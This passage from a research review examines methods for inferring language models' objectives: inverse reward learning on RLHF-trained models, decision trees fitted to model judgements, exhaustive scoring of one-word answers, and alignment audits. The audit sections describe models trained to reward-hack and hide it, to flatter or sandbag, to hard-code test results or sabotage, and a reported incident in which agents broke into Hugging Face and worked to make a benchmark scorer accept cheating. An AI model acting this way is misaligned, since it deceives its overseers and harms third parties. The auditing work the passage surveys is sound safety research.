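Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested IRL on a reward they had chosen themselves. They used RLHF to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then fitted a new reward to score non-toxic text from the RLHF-trained model above toxic text from the original model. This new reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of a text.

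On 500 held-out comments, half of them toxic, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84% correctly, and the one from the larger model 89%. Both were slightly more accurate than the original classifier. A recovered reward should also reproduce the training reward's mistakes, so the higher accuracy is not an improvement here, though it would be in a toxicity filter.

A more serious problem is that the pairs were sorted by toxicity, which already revealed the objective. Any classifier that learns from toxic and non-toxic examples will learn to detect toxicity, whatever the language model's objective was. An auditor who did not know the objective could not have sorted the examples this way.

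Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the models on the recovered rewards. The table shows how often the retrained models produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations.

| Reward used in RLHF | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original classifier | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
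| Reward recovered after poor RLHF | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. The larger model hardly changed under any reward, so its results can't show much about which reward was right.

Fitting produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model, one after each pass through the data. Eight of them classified about equally well but gave rewards of very different sizes. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, since different versions might reflect different human preferences. But all the versions came from the same data, so their differences depend on when the fitting stopped and contain no information about different people's preferences.

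Bou and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, removed some of these weaknesses. For each prompt, they took one continuation from the trained model and one from the earlier model, and used Bayesian IRL to find a distribution over reward weights. Their models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They also ran the method on models trained for helpfulness, using a different reward model as the ground truth.

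| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Toxicity, AUROC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness, pairs ranked correctly | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Helpfulness, AUROC for single texts | 0.70 | 0.70 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good text gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The larger model's toxicity reward was easier to recover, but size made almost no difference for helpfulness. One reason may be that the recovered reward scores the answer without the prompt, and an answer's helpfulness depends on the prompt more than its toxicity does.

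Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. A model retrained on the reward from the first round alone avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did. Accuracy on pairs may not reveal such a failure. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in a single round ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 75.2% for one fitted over five rounds.

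Their method also gives the uncertainty of each reward. If $\phi_j(o)$ is the value of feature $j$ for a text and $\sigma_j^2$ is the remaining variance of that feature's weight, the variance of the reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)]=\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2$$

Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. The formula nearly guarantees a high correlation. They standardised the features, so $\phi_j$ measures how far a text is from the average, and the variance grows with $\phi_j^2$ whether or not the reward is right. The variance is still useful for detecting unfamiliar text. When they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, it identified the affected outputs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance. But low variance does not mean that the reward is correct. If the features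 leave out something that matters, as some accounts of the delivery robot left out $w$, more data will reduce the variance around the wrong weights.

### Trees fitted to a model's judgements

Anyone who can query a language model can ask it which of two answers is better. Li (2025), in a post for the open-source project RLHFlow, did this with some 30 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2,448 pairs came from HelpSteer2, a data set in which people had rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li showed each model every pair in both orders, and counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer both times. Thirteen models were consistent on fewer than half of the pairs, and Li dropped those that were consistent on fewer than 20%.

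Li then fitted a decision tree to each model's choices, with up to three levels of splits on the differences in ratings. GPT-4o's tree was much like the one fitted to people's choices. Both split first on helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B split first on verbosity, and Li concluded that this model overvalues detail.

The first question in a tree can depend on the sample, as it did for the robot, so Li also averaged the importance of each rating over 100 refitted trees. Small Llama models still relied heavily on verbosity. The agreement between GPT-4o and people is less informative than it looks, because rating overall helpfulness is close to saying which answer one prefers. A tree without that rating might show more about what each judge means by "better".

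These trees describe how a model judges other people's answers. The model may use different criteria when it writes its own, and its training reward may have differed from both. To connect the tree to the training reward, an investigator could check whether reinforcement learning made Llama-3.1-8B's answers longer.

Li also built a reward model with a tree as its last stage. A network with 27 billion parameters predicts the five ratings for each answer, and the tree compares them. The model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of answers, while the network it was built from scored 94.3. The network also had some extra training, so the tree may not be the reason for the higher score. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls such scores "a proxy for a proxy", since a reward model that ranks pairs more accurately does not necessarily produce a better language model when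 used in training.

A person can follow the tree's questions but not how the network arrived at the ratings. A tree that compares answers may also fail to correspond to any reward function. Suppose it looks at correctness only when the helpfulness ratings differ by less than 0.03, and three answers have these ratings:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 3 |
| B | 2.02 | 2 |
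| C | 2.04 | 1 |

The tree ranks A above B and B above C for correctness, but C above A for helpfulness. Giving each answer a single reward cannot reproduce this cycle.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Investigators can query a public reward model directly. Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. This covers every one-token answer, so it cannot miss faults that a sample of those answers might.

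Reward models built for similar purposes differed in which words they scored highest and lowest. Of two models from the same developer, one gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and the other to "freedom" and "opportunity". The first gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave words for minority groups some of their lowest scores. Christian and colleagues think the words for these groups appear too often in the rejected answers that the models learned from.

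Some of the differences come from pretraining. Reward models built on the same base model tended to agree more, even after controlling for their RewardBench scores. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and this effect remained significant in five of the ten models after controlling for how positive each word is. So even an exact copy of the training reward would contain biases that nobody chose when collecting the comparisons.

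The wording of the question also affected the scores. Some noncommittal answers, such as "depends", scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever, so asking for the worst did not simply reverse the ranking. The reward for an answer therefore can't be summarised as a fixed value for each word.

The method cannot list every longer answer, because two tokens already give 16 billion combinations for a Llama model. Christian and colleagues instead used an automated search for longer sequences and found similar biases. Chatbots rarely answer with a lone code fragment or slur, and the penalty for diverging from the reference model discourages them from starting to do so. Whether the biases affect a chatbot depends on how the reward model ranks the answers the chatbot might plausibly give.

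### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can only score an audit if they know the right answer, so they train a model to have a known objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three of them detected the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Two of the techniques in that study get around a model's training as an assistant by having it write the user's next message or continue plain text outside any conversation.

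What auditors can find depends partly on their access. Sheshadri and colleagues contrast this success with a later game by Taylor and colleagues, where black-box access (sending text and reading the replies) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Human teams can play such an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with language model agents in July 2025. One agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another solved the auditing game in 13% of attempts under standard settings, according to a summary of the work.

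AuditBench extends this to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. According to the researchers' March 2026 summary, models trained on documents initially admitted to their behaviour in about 51% of tests, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger of two methods of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

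An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the tools it could use besides ordinary chat.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated openings for the user's messages | 53.2% |
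| Many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last two tools made the agent worse on average. Honesty steering often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports. Tools for looking inside a model helped in some cases, but not with the models trained most strongly not to confess. Success across tools averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

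Like the delivery robot's fault, one planted behaviour depends on who is present. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When the tool had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An investigator who had never thought of $w$ could discover it this way.

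The agent sometimes guessed wrong despite good evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, one tool found features for competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

These scores probably overstate how well such an agent would do in a real audit, since nobody would be there to say which of its ten guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge from ordinary training. The audits' answer key lists behaviours rather than rewards, because the researchers planted the behaviours through imitation and training on documents, without using a reward function.

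Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so this was an easier test than AuditBench. *Gram* (2026) describes audits of Google's Gemini models, which had not been deliberately trained to misbehave. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage, and many of these cases seemed to come from "overeagerness". Because there was no known answer to check the audits against, it is hard to say how many cases they missed.

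### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity benchmark, and investigators had to infer the agents' aims without a recovered reward. OpenAI initially said that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and written, with help from Redwood Research. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR concluded the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they found a way to cheat within four hours and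 then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This supports METR's reading, since agents that could already cheat had less need for the solutions. However, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, and the report quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Even if METR is right about the aim, several rewards could have produced it, such as one for passing the benchmark with no penalty for cheating, or one with a penalty that the agents expected to avoid. METR has called for investigations that trace such motives back to training and deployment conditions, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

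### Which results apply to current models

| Evidence | Access needed | Largest systems studied | Known answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL on answers | Outputs from before and after RLHF | 8 billion parameters | Yes, the training reward |
| Trees fitted to judgements | Answers to questions | Commercial models of 2024 | No |
| Scores for one-word answers | The reward model | 27 billion parameters | No |
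| AuditBench | Chat, and internal activity for some tools | 70 billion parameters | Yes, a planted behaviour |
| METR's investigation | Transcripts and the developer's cooperation | OpenAI's internal agents of July 2026 | No |

Researchers have used only two of these methods, audits and reading transcripts, on recent frontier models. Li's method would also work on any model that answers questions, though its trees describe models that developers have since replaced. Scoring one-word answers takes a few hundred thousand queries per prompt regardless of the reward model's size, so access is a bigger obstacle than computing power.

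Model size may not be the main difficulty for IRL either. Fitting a weighted sum of a model's internal features takes little computation, and the toxicity results improved with larger models. But the experiments recovered one property at a time from continuations of about 20 tokens, while current models learn from several rewards at once, and agents like those in the Hugging Face case act over days. GRACE, which has a language model write the reward as code, worked on longer tasks such as operating a phone, but its experts were not language models with an unknown objective.

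None of the 13 tool configurations in AuditBench infers a reward, and the IRL studies gave their methods a property to look for. Researchers could combine auditing with IRL by using reinforcement learning to train a small model on an odd reward, such as one that favours answers mentioning the weather when the user seems to be in a hurry. One group would apply IRL to outputs from before and after training, while another would question the model. Neither group would know the reward, so the experiment would test whether IRL can find an objective without being given a property to look for.
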